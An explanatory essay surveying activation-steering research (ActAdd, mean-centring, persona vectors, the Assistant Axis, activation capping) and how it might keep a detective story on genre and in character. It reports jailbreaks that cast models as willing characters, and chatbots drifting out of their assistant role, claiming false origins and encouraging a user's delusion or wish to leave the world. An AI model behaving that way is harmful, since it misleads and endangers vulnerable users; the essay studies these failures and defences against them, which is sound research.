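A comment on the forum post *ActAdd steering language models without optimization* suggests that perplexity could fail to reveal a side effect. The vector may also multiply the probability of wedding words on unrelated topics, where they are so rare that average perplexity hardly changes. In a sample of the documents, the vector made "bride" about five times as likely on average. Suppose that in a detective story it raised the chance of any wedding word from 0.01% to 0.05% per token. Perplexity would rise by only about 0.04%, but the chance of at least one wedding word in 2,000 tokens would rise from 18% to 63%. Once such a word appears, self-conditioning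 can pull the story further toward weddings.

Turner and colleagues tested the vector on generated text by applying it at different layers to the prompt "I went up to my friend and said". It worked best at layer 6, where more than 90% of the continuations contained a wedding word, compared with about 2% without steering. But they had chosen this prompt because it gave the model an opportunity to bring up weddings. When they used a more general prompt and single-word vectors for other topics, on-topic continuations, as judged by GPT-3.5, increased by 5% to 20%, except for art, where the increase was less than 5%.

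The wedding results replicated on GPT-J, another base model. On the 13-billion-parameter version of the first Llama model, several other vectors worked, but three failed, including one that had made GPT-2-XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

### Mean-centring and story genres

Fantasy fiction, unlike love, has no obvious opposite to use as the second prompt. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) replaced the two prompts with two collections of text. They averaged the model's activations over stories in the wanted genre, then subtracted the average over a sample of ordinary training text.

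The subtraction is necessary because a model's activations are not spread evenly around zero. All of them share an offset, whatever the text is about. If $f$ is the direction for the genre, $\alpha$ its average strength in the stories and $b$ the shared offset, then

$$\mu_{\text{genre}} \approx \alpha f + b, \qquad \mu_{\text{ordinary}} \approx b, \qquad \mu_{\text{genre}} - \mu_{\text{ordinary}} \approx \alpha f$$

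Averaging over many stories also cancels most of what is peculiar to each one.

Suppose activations have two dimensions and average (10, 1) on ordinary text, (10, 3) on fantasy stories and (11, 1) on sports stories. The fantasy and sports averages are only about 12 degrees apart, so steering with either would have much the same effect. After subtracting the average for ordinary text, fantasy becomes (0, 2) and sports becomes (1, 0), which are at right angles.

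Jorgensen and colleagues looked up which tokens each vector promoted most at one of the later layers of GPT-2-XL. Without centring, the fantasy, science fiction and sports vectors had the same top five tokens, including "unthinkable", "enormous" and "fateful". With centring, the fantasy list included "enchanted" and "mystical", and the sports list included "victorious" and "cheering".

For the story test, the researchers used GPT-2 Small, also a base model. GPT-3.5 wrote the sample stories, 200 for each of the three genres, meant to be at most ten lines long. The researchers cut stories in half and had GPT-2 Small continue them for 80 tokens while a vector pushed the text towards another genre. They then counted words that had appeared in only one genre's stories. Steering made the new genre's words more common and the old genre's words rarer.

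In an example from Llama 2 7B, a parent describes a son who has been out kicking a football. In the unsteered version, the boy announces that he will be a professional player. With the fantasy vector, he reports a strange creature in the garden, and the parent rushes out and finds a fairy. The story shifts to fantasy smoothly, since it keeps the family and the house and the new event follows from the earlier ones.

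However, counting genre words can't distinguish a continuation like that one from a jumble of magical vocabulary. The test also moved stories out of their genre, whereas a writer whose detective story is drifting wants to keep it in its genre. Adding a vector built from a few hundred detective stories should steer the text in the right direction, and the writer could subtract a second vector built from product reviews, but Jorgensen and colleagues didn't try anything like this.

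### When steering moves the story off topic

Other results from base models show that steering can cause drift as well as prevent it. In another test by Turner and colleagues, models continued negative film reviews while a vector made from "Love" and "Hate" steered them towards praise. With Llama 3 8B, apparently in its base version, the share of positive continuations rose from 42% to 67%, but the similarity in meaning between each continuation and its prompt fell from 0.43 to 0.28. Not all of this fall is drift, because a continuation that reverses a review's opinion will differ somewhat from it in meaning. The base model OPT changed less on both measures.

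In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) steered verb tense and aspect, rather than topic, in two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They had each model write any sentence, copy a sentence, and put a sentence into a different tense or aspect. The prompts for the last two tasks included worked examples. The models always chose the most likely token, so any difference between the steered and unsteered text came from the steering vector.

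Klerings and colleagues compared the two texts with BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning on which identical texts score 1. Among outputs where steering had worked, the average score was 0.56 for open sentences, 0.69 for copying and 0.77 for changing the tense or aspect. The last two tasks determine most of the content, so the vector can change less of it. A story leaves far more of the content open, so 0.56 is probably the more relevant figure for fiction.

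The examples are stranger than the averages because the subject changes along with the tense. Asked for a random sentence, Llama wrote that the sun was shining brightly. With a vector for the future tense, it wrote about going to the store for milk. With the present-tense vector, all three published outputs begin with someone aged 25 introducing themselves. Perhaps the vector also encoded subjects that often go with that tense in the training text. A writer who used a tense vector to keep the Marsh story in the past tense might find that it also changed the plot.

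Steering for less time helped. In one copying example, the model had to repeat "It is snowing." When Klerings and colleagues steered it towards the past tense only at the token before the verb, it wrote "It was snowing." When they kept steering as it generated, the sentence began "It was a day". They looked closely at only a handful of sentences, but steering for less time seems sensible for stories too.

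Many later experiments steer at every token. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues average the difference in activations between many pairs of examples and add the result at every token after the user's prompt. This steering won't fade as the text grows, but it also affects sentences that needed no correction.

Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, used this method to study side effects in three instruction-tuned models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. They steered answers to 11 sets of questions, for example towards or away from choosing a small reward now over a larger one later. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then scored the steered and unsteered answers on 15 features of the writing, such as formality and repetition.

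The three models, 11 sets and 15 features gave 495 comparisons, of which 424 showed a statistically significant change. Ambiguity increased in 94% of its comparisons, contradiction in 91% and repetition in 61%. None of the features correlated closely with perplexity, so a fluency check based on perplexity could easily miss these changes. Metaphors also became more common, but in a detective story extra contradictions would be worse.

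The set-up may have caused some of the contradiction. A vector that pushes an answer from one option towards its opposite could make the model produce arguments for both, whereas a vector for a genre has no such opposite. With up to 1,000 questions in a set, even a small change can be statistically significant. But the changes in ambiguity and contradiction were large and went in the same direction in all three models.

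### Correcting one vector with another

Adarsh and colleagues' remedy is to add a second vector:

$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha v_b + s\beta v_d$$

Here $v_b$ is the vector for the intended behaviour and $\alpha$ is its strength. The vector $v_d$ is the average activation of answers that strongly show a feature, such as formality, minus the average for answers that lack it. Its strength $\beta$ is proportional to the size of $\alpha$, and $s$ is 1 to restore a lost feature or −1 to remove an unwanted one. In one variant, the researchers added $v_d$ at a different layer, and in another they removed the part of it that overlapped with $v_b$.

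They tried this on six features and restored the original score in 78% of cases. In about 93%, the model still preferred the option that the first vector had steered it towards. Removing a feature was generally easier than putting one back. For depth of reasoning, for instance, removing it succeeded 96% of the time and putting it back 63%.

Repetition, the fault most like a base model's loops, was the exception, with a success rate of only 48%. The unsteered answers contained too little repetition to build a vector from, so the researchers had to use steered answers, and that vector may have included part of the behaviour they were steering. When they read 484 of the successful corrections from all six features, 74% had no obvious defect and 16% repeated themselves.

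A writer would probably have lower success rates. Adarsh and colleagues corrected only answers in which a feature had gone from one end of the scale to the other. They raised the strength of the correction until it worked, then counted the case as a success. Someone steering a story would have to notice the fault and then search for the right strength. If the fault were a repeated paragraph, it would be quicker to delete it and generate another.

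### AxBench and the comparison with prompting

Steering is worth this trouble only if it does something better than prompting. The best-known comparison is AxBench, a 2025 benchmark in which a model answers ordinary requests while bringing in a given concept. Each answer gets three scores from 0 to 2, for how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the request and how fluent it is. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which a single low score lowers more than it would an ordinary average. For example, scores of 2, 2 and 0.5 have an ordinary average of 1.5 but a harmonic mean of 1.

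Prompting performed best in the original comparison. Sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations into many features that people can examine and steer with, did particularly poorly. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebutted this result in *Steering LLMs?*. They used labelled examples to choose and label the features, and came close to the benchmark's results for LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that takes little compute. So at least some of the poor performance came from picking the wrong features.

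*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, September 2026) describes a steering method that had a higher overall score than prompting on all six models tested. The method trains small additions to the attention parts of each network, so its effect on the activations depends on the text, unlike that of a fixed vector. The gain over prompting ranged from 0.06 for Qwen3-4B (1.53 to 1.59) to 0.65 for Llama-3.2-3B (0.97 to 1.62). MetaSteer included the concept more reliably than prompting on all six models, but followed the request less well on five of them. For Gemma-2-2B, the score for following requests dropped from 1.77 to 1.47. This looks like the familiar side effect in which a stronger push towards the concept pulls the answer away from what the user asked for. MetaSteer also requires training on thousands of preferred and rejected answers, so its success is weak evidence about the simple vectors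 used on GPT-2-XL.

Those six models were instruction-tuned, which gives prompting an advantage it would not have on a base model. When Turner and colleagues tried to make the base model OPT less toxic, its toxicity score was 0.134 without any intervention, 0.112 with steering and 0.200 with prompting. But the prompting result came from an earlier paper and was based on text sampled from the full distribution, while the steered text was generated with nucleus sampling at 0.3. The fairest comparison on a base model would be with a prompt written as a well-made document, such as the title page and ninth chapter of a Marsh novel, and none of these studies included one.

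Unlike a prompt, steering takes up no space in the context and lets the user adjust its strength gradually. But it requires access to the model's activations, which companies that offer models over the internet generally don't provide.

### Keeping a topic and keeping a plot

A topic vector can keep a continuation on topic but lose the scene, as one of Turner and colleagues' own examples shows. They steered GPT-2-XL with a vector made from a sentence about constantly talking about weddings and the negation of that sentence. For the prompt about going up to a friend, the steered continuation was "I'm going to talk about the wedding in this episode of Wedding Season", followed by praise for the episode. This would get full marks on a count of wedding words, but the friend is no longer mentioned and the scene has become a television or podcast introduction.

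A detective vector could fail in the same way without even leaving the genre. Here is an invented continuation:

> Marsh found the body in the study. The murderer had left no clue. She examined the clue and arrested the murderer. In the study, Marsh found the body.

A detective story steered with a fixed vector can stay on topic in every sentence and still make no sense as a whole. The vector adds the same numbers to the activations on page one and page forty, whatever has happened in between. A plot depends on facts that change, such as who is dead and who has the railway ticket, and the model can only get those from the text.

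Strong steering may even make it harder for the model to use the story's facts. Turner and colleagues made one vector from "Anger" and "Calm" that worked well with a coefficient of 10, which made it nearly ten times as large as the activations it was added to. They estimate that about 90% of the residual stream at those tokens came from the vector and 10% from the prompt. GPT-2-XL still wrote readable sentences, partly because the vector was added only to the first few tokens. Adding a vector of that size to every token could obscure much of what the story has established. A wedding vector with a coefficient of 100 made even the model's grammar break down.

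A weak vector is therefore better suited to things that should stay constant throughout a story, such as its genre or Marsh's terseness. Researchers have looked for directions that represent characters and have steered single attention heads. Anything that changes between chapters still has to be in the context.

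## Steering characters with persona directions

Steering vectors can change a text's topic, for example to weddings, and researchers have also used them to change who seems to be speaking. They do this with persona directions, which are directions in activation space that correspond to a character or trait. *The Assistant Axis*, from January 2026, maps hundreds of characters this way and includes a test on base models. Its researchers were studying chatbots rather than fiction, and wanted to know what happens inside one when it stops behaving like an assistant and how to prevent this.

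### One vector for each character

The researchers studied three instruction-tuned models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With Claude Sonnet 4's help, they listed 275 roles, including humans such as an editor or a gamer and nonhumans such as a ghost or a hive. Each role had five system prompts telling the model to play it. They combined each prompt with 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. This produced 1,200 answers per role.

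GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each answer played the role. For the answers that did, the researchers averaged the residual stream at a middle layer over all the tokens to get a vector for the role. Some roles had two vectors, one from answers in which the model fully became the character and one from answers in which it still called itself an AI. Each model had between 377 and 463 vectors.

To find how the characters differ, the researchers used principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the direction along which a set of points is most spread out. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and the model gives (9, 5) for a reviewer, (7, 6) for a tutor, (3, 4) for a bard and (1, 5) for a ghost. Their average is (5, 5), and most of the spread around it is in the first number. The main direction is only about 6 degrees from the first number's axis and accounts for 96% of the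 spread. A person then has to work out what the direction means by looking at the characters at each end.

In all three models, the main direction had practical roles such as reviewer, evaluator and consultant at one end, and figures such as bards, ghosts and tricksters at the other. When the models answered the same questions without a role, their average was close to the practical end, 3% of the way from the most extreme practical role to the opposite extreme. On the next nine directions, the average was well inside the range of the roles. The second direction ran from collective beings, such as a swarm, to individuals, such as a teenager, in Qwen and Llama, but it differed in Gemma.

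The researchers defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as the average activation of the default answers minus the average of the vectors for fully played roles:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

At the middle layer, this vector had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the main direction, where 1 means identical directions. The researchers recommend the subtraction for other models because the main direction in those models might separate characters differently.

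Four persona directions covered 70% of the variation among roles in Gemma, compared with eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. But on ordinary chat answers, all the persona directions together explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. Most of the rest probably reflects the answer's topic and sentence structure. The main direction may also be almost the same for two detectives who differ only in a minor preference.

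### What moves a chatbot along the axis

Steering the tuned models with a vector that pointed away from the Assistant made them play their roles more fully. Playing an economist, the unsteered Qwen said Alibaba had developed it when asked where it came from. With some steering, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering tended to make the models mystical whatever their role. Llama, playing a planner, named itself Ka'zion and spoke of the whispers of the cosmos. A writer using a tuned model might want some steering, but not enough to make every character mystical.

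The researchers also tracked the models' positions during conversations of up to 15 turns, with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 playing the user. They ran 100 conversations in each of four areas. All three tracked models drifted in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of AI consciousness, but hardly at all when helping with code or writing.

The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the reply's position, but only about 10% of the change in position from the previous reply. The researchers conclude that a model's position depends mostly on what the user has just said, and much less on its previous position. This is further evidence that conversation length alone does not explain persona drift. However, as the researchers acknowledge, a message in the tenth turn also reflects the nine turns before it, so the result can't rule out a gradual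 build-up.

Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models close to the Assistant. Emotional confessions moved them away, and so did requests to write in a particular voice, such as a rougher, more ironic one. By this measure, a chatbot that writes a convincing Inspector Marsh has already drifted. The paper's goal is a stable Assistant, which is nearly the opposite of a novelist's goal of a stable fictional character.

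Distance from the Assistant was only moderately correlated with harmful behaviour. The researchers had a harmless first exchange with each of the 275 roles and then asked one of 440 harmful questions. The further the first answer was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

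### Activation capping

Activation addition changes every token it is applied to by the same amount, whether or not anything has gone wrong. To keep chatbots in character, the researchers used a conditional method they call activation capping, which acts only when the activations fall below a set level on the axis:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at one token, $v$ is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and the projection $\langle h, v\rangle$ measures how far $h$ lies along the axis. The threshold $\tau$ is the lowest projection allowed, so the "cap" is a lower limit.

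Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions, $v$ is (0.6, 0.8), and the threshold is 4. At some token, $h$ is (5, 0). Its projection is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3, which is 1 below the threshold. The formula adds 1 × $v$, giving (5.6, 0.8), and the new projection is 4. The table compares this with adding 2 × $v$ at every token.

| Residual stream | Projection before | After capping at 4 | After adding 2 × $v$ |
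|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| (5, 0) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| (5, −2.5) | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Capping leaves the first token unchanged and raises the other two to the threshold. The constant vector pushes the first token further than necessary and still leaves the third too low. A stronger vector would raise the third enough but distort the first even more.

The researchers applied the cap at eight neighbouring layers out of 64 in Qwen and 16 out of 80 in Llama, since capping a single layer had too little effect. They tested the method on 1,100 jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to do what its training discourages. These prompts cast the model as a character willing to help. Without capping, they produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time across the three models. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%, which would still leave roughly a quarter to a third of all answers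 harmful.

Capping at this setting caused no overall loss on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence, and a few scores rose slightly. The researchers chose the setting after trying many, apparently on the same jailbreaks and tests, so results might be somewhat worse on new prompts. They set the threshold at about the Assistant's average projection. Many ordinary assistant answers must fall a little below that average, so capping probably alters them too.

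They then replayed some long conversations with capping, using the same user messages. In one, Qwen's original reply to a user with worried relatives included the line "You're not losing touch with reality." With capping, its replies were more cautious about AI consciousness and did not encourage the delusion. In another, Llama's original reply endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped reply recognised the distress. These are selected cases with simulated users, but the replays show the method working over many turns of a model's own text, which few steering experiments test.

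The drawback for fiction is that these methods changed the characters. When the researchers used ordinary steering to push Llama towards the Assistant, a character described as a violent eco-extremist recommended boycotts and reports to regulators. Capped Qwen would still play a broker who arranges insider trading, but it redirected the user to legal alternatives or refused to answer. A murderer capped in the same way would help Inspector Marsh solve the case, which would spoil the plot.

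### The Assistant Axis in base models

Since the Assistant comes from instruction tuning, the axis might have been created by it too. The researchers tested this in two ways.

First, they gave the base version of Gemma 2 27B the role-play answers that the tuned version had written, recorded its activations and repeated the analysis. The first three directions had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the tuned model. The base model therefore separated characters in nearly the same way when it read their answers. But it did not write any of these answers, so the comparison is weak evidence of which characters it would produce by itself.

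The researchers also report that each role's vector was almost identical in the two versions, with a similarity above 0.99. This is weaker evidence than it looks if they didn't first remove the offset that all activations share. The similarities between the main directions don't have this problem. The lists of roles at the ends of those directions are harder to use, because the paper prints the same Gemma list twice, once as the tuned model's and once as the base model's. The other list includes "detective" among the five roles nearest the Assistant, so in one version of Gemma, Marsh would be closer to a consultant than to a bard.

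In the second test, the researchers steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B by adding the axis from each model's tuned version to the base model's activations. A base model won't reliably answer "Who are you?", so they gave it the start of a text in which somebody describes themselves. Some openings led into the speaker's purpose ("My job is to") and others into the speaker's traits ("I would describe myself as"). None identified the speaker as an AI. For each opening and steering strength, the base model wrote 400 continuations of up to 512 tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarised them and sorted them into eight to ten categories.

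Steering towards the Assistant produced more speakers with supportive and professional jobs, such as therapists and consultants. In both models, far fewer speakers described a spiritual or religious purpose. Speakers also called themselves friendly, kind and helpful more often. Other changes varied by model. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing, anxious and stubborn. Llama's speakers called themselves creative, curious or open-minded less often.

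The vector that moves a chatbot towards its assistant character also moves a base model towards helpful human characters. The researchers infer that the Assistant is mostly built from human characters already in the base model, and that tuning later adds other associations, such as being an AI. The experiment supports the first part of this inference fairly well, because if tuning had created the vector, adding it to a base model should have produced noise, or at least nothing so easy to recognise.

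The researchers found the axis in tuned models and then looked for its meaning in base models, so a direction that matters greatly to a chatbot might be minor among the characters a base model usually writes. Their results therefore do not show that a base model contains a finished assistant character. When DeepSeek's base model simulated conversations with AI assistants, a few words of description could turn the assistant into a conspiracy theorist. Helpful people in the training text are probably an important source for the Assistant, but not the only one.

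The result is more encouraging for steering a base model's characters, because a vector taken from role-play in a tuned model had an understandable effect on the base model's speakers, even though the base model had never learned to follow role-play instructions. A writer could therefore have a tuned model act out many characters and use the resulting vectors on its base version. But the researchers looked at who was speaking in a short continuation, and did not check whether the speaker was still the same person several pages later.

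### The persona selection model and its critics

This picture of the Assistant fits the broader account in *The persona selection model*, which Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic published a month later. According to the paper, a language model learns to simulate many characters from existing text, and later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Anthropic gives the example of Claude telling employees that it would deliver snacks in person, wearing a blazer and tie. This is a strange thing for a computer program to claim, but it makes sense if the Assistant is a character assembled from text about people.

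On this account, if a developer rewards some behaviour, the model may learn what sort of character would behave that way and take on that character's other traits too. Marks, Lindsey and Olah therefore recommend thinking about an assistant's psychology in roughly human terms, and adding examples of admirable AI characters to the training text.

The base-model experiment supports the part of the account about where the Assistant comes from, but the support is not independent, because Lindsey also worked on the Assistant Axis. The experiment also leaves open whether the character explains everything the chatbot does, since the network could have learned other habits in training that do not belong to any character. On the persona selection account, the network only predicts what the Assistant would probably do, and does not use the character to pursue goals of its own. Its proponents say they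 are unsure how complete this account is.

The forum post *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* addresses this uncertainty by examining three common ways of training an assistant to behave well. It argues that the effect of each depends on how much of the model's behaviour its persona explains. If the persona explains nearly all of it, improving the character is enough. Otherwise, a developer could have a well-behaved character and still be surprised by the model. The post clarifies the question but doesn't settle it, because it offers analysis and no experiments.

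One reader of the original essay thought that its ideas were a year or two behind what people who work closely with these models already understood, and that it did not fit models with extensive character training very well, but was pleased that it did not claim originality. Another replied that it also covered recent work and contained some original ideas and results. The objection about character training matters most here, because a heavily trained assistant can bring its own manner into whatever it writes, while a speaker in a base model lasts only as long as the text supports it. Anyone who treats both as characters in a story has to explain why the assistant is so much harder to get rid of.

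### Vectors for single traits

Steering with a whole character is imprecise if the only fault is that Marsh has become talkative. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues made vectors for single traits, such as malice, flattery and the habit of inventing facts. They wrote five pairs of system prompts, with one prompt in each pair asking for the trait and the other discouraging it. The model answers 20 questions under each of the ten prompts, for a total of 200 answers. The persona vector is the average activation of the answers that show the trait minus the average of those that don't.

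Such a vector can help monitor the model without changing it. As the model writes, software can project its activations onto the vector and detect when the projection rises. For fiction, Loom could use this to flag any branch in which Marsh starts to sound chatty, and the writer could then decide whether to prune it.

Chen and colleagues also used the vectors to screen training data. For each example, they compared the projection of the training answer onto a trait's vector with the projection of the model's own answer. If the training answers lie much further along the flattery vector, training on them will probably make the model flatter more. The same method could screen detective stories for talkative detectives before a base model is fine-tuned on them. But Chen and colleagues worked with instruction-tuned models, and a base model might need vectors made from contrasting passages of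 prose instead of contrasting instructions.

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) examined how steering with trait vectors can make text incoherent. They tested six traits, including a humorous persona and a helpless one they call "the loser", on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GPT-4.1-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence.

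Strengthening a trait damaged coherence sooner and more severely than suppressing it. Standard tests mostly failed to detect the damage. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, scores changed by less than half a percentage point for every trait except the habit of inventing facts, even at strengths where the models' answers had become incoherent. Perplexity was also a poor guide, and scores for following instructions fell only after coherence did. Activation capping therefore warrants some caution, since its researchers judged the side effects largely by similar tests. But capping pushes the model towards a character it plays all the time, so it probably does less harm than forcing an unusual one.

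### Steering three attention heads

Izawa and colleagues suspected that the residual stream was the wrong place to add a vector. The stream also carries facts, places and times, so changing it can disturb much more than the persona. They therefore looked for where the persona first enters the stream.

Comparing trait vectors from layer to layer, they found that the direction turned sharply after one attention layer and then stayed almost constant. It was the 20th layer in Qwen and the 14th in Llama. They then measured how much each attention head in that layer contributed:

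$$s_i = \langle p_i,\ p \rangle, \qquad p = \sum_i p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is head $i$'s part of the persona vector and $p$ is the total for the layer. For example, if two heads supply (3, 1) and (1, −1), the total is (4, 0). Their scores are 12 and 4, so the first head accounts for three quarters of the result. The second components, 1 and −1, cancel, so they don't count towards the persona.

In each model, three heads scored much higher than the others, and they were largely the same three for all six traits. Izawa and colleagues call them style modulation heads because steering them changed the manner of an answer with little effect on its facts. They report that adding the persona vector only at these heads produced the traits with much less loss of coherence than adding it to the residual stream.

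This division would suit fiction well, since a writer might want to make Marsh terse without changing facts of the story, such as who is dead. But the evidence comes from single answers by two small tuned models, and a GPT model scored nearly all of it. Izawa and colleagues did not test a base model. The two versions of Gemma were so similar that it seems plausible a base model would have the same style heads as its tuned version, in which case finding them would take little work.

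### Characters with unexpected traits

Steering with any vector averaged over many answers will push a character towards what is typical, but good characters are often unusual. Marsh might hate gadgets but adore her motorcycle, and steering with a vector for people who hate gadgets could easily remove her love of the motorcycle.

Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, worked on this problem with survey respondents. They call an answer incongruous if it is unlikely given the person's background but true of that person. In one of their examples, a climate activist opposes phasing out coal because she worries about the electricity supply. A model that relies on what activists usually think will give the wrong answer for her.

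Their method, QuirkyMind, trains small additions to a model whose own weights stay fixed, so it is not activation steering in the sense used so far. A separate program turns the person's background and the question into a summary, and a trained component converts the summary into 32 "soft tokens", which are lists of numbers that the model reads as if they were words. Training then goes through the person's answers one at a time and alternates between two aims. One is to make the model produce the right words. The other is to bring its internal summary of the person closer to the true answer $r$ than to the other options, by minimising

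$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(s(r)/\kappa)}{\sum_{r'} \exp(s(r')/\kappa)}$$

Here $s(r)$ is the similarity between the internal summary and answer $r$, the sum covers all the answer options, and $\kappa$ sets how sharply the formula separates them.

Before training, the activist's summary might have a similarity of 0.7 with "yes, phase out coal" and 0.5 with "no", her true answer. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the true answer has a share of only 12%, and the loss is 2.1. If the model learns in training that she is an exception to the rule, and the similarities change to 0.4 and 0.8, the share rises to 98% and the loss falls to about 0.02.

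Chu and colleagues tested it on respondents to seven Pew surveys, using models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They do not say whether the models were base or instruction-tuned. About 61% of the cases in the full dataset were incongruous, meaning the person held an unexpected opinion. The table gives the percentage of answers the models predicted correctly.

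| Model | All answers, prompt only | All answers, QuirkyMind | Incongruous, prompt only | Incongruous, QuirkyMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.8 | 40.7 | 28.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28.1 | 37.6 | 27.8 | 36.5 |
| Mistral 3 8B | 27.4 | 38.9 | 26.8 | 38.2 |

Accuracy improved modestly, but the models still got most answers wrong. With QuirkyMind, the models also had the person's earlier answers in the context, which would help on its own. A test with Llama partly separates the effect of the method from the effect of that context, because ordinary adapter training without the special steps averaged about 31% outside politics, compared with 39% for the full method.

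Llama's politics results are inconsistent. Chu and colleagues report 48.4% for all answers, but 17.9% for the expected answers and 12.3% for the incongruous ones, and the combined figure must fall between those two. If the true figure is closer to 14%, Llama's overall score falls from 40.7% to about 36%. Qwen's politics score was 30.8%, but it varied by about 23 points between runs.

The method did not eliminate drift either. Chu and colleagues sorted roughly 400 errors by cause. In the largest group, about 36%, the persona faded as the conversation grew. In about another 12%, the model resolved a person's contradictory opinions into a consistent set. They also had the models write opinions in their own words, but their settings allow at most 16 new tokens. That is enough to mention Marsh's motorcycle, but hardly enough for a scene in which she rides it.

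### Persona directions in a long story

The researchers in these studies did not try to keep a fictional character steady through a long story. They steered only two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, and the continuations were about a page long. The longest tests were the capped conversations, which used tuned models and a character those models could already play.

Of these methods, capping seems the best suited to a long story, if the writer replaces the Assistant with her own character. She could collect a few hundred short passages in which Marsh speaks in character and an equal number in which other people speak in similar scenes. The difference between their average activations would give a Marsh direction, and she could set the threshold at the low end of Marsh's normal range. As long as Marsh stayed terse, the program would do nothing. If she began to praise a lamp, the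 program would move the activations back toward her normal range, with a larger correction the further they had drifted. A constant vector, by contrast, would apply equally to every sentence and might make her increasingly terse until she stopped speaking.

A story has more than one speaker, however, and a Marsh threshold applied to every token would pull the salesman, the constable and the murderer towards Marsh. Software could switch between thresholds fairly easily in a play, where each line begins with a name. Prose is harder because a single sentence may contain the narrator's description, Marsh's thought and somebody else's words. The writer would also have to lower the threshold manually when the plot gives Marsh a reason to change. Otherwise, the program would treat the scene in which Marsh finally breaks down over Hale's death as an error and correct it.
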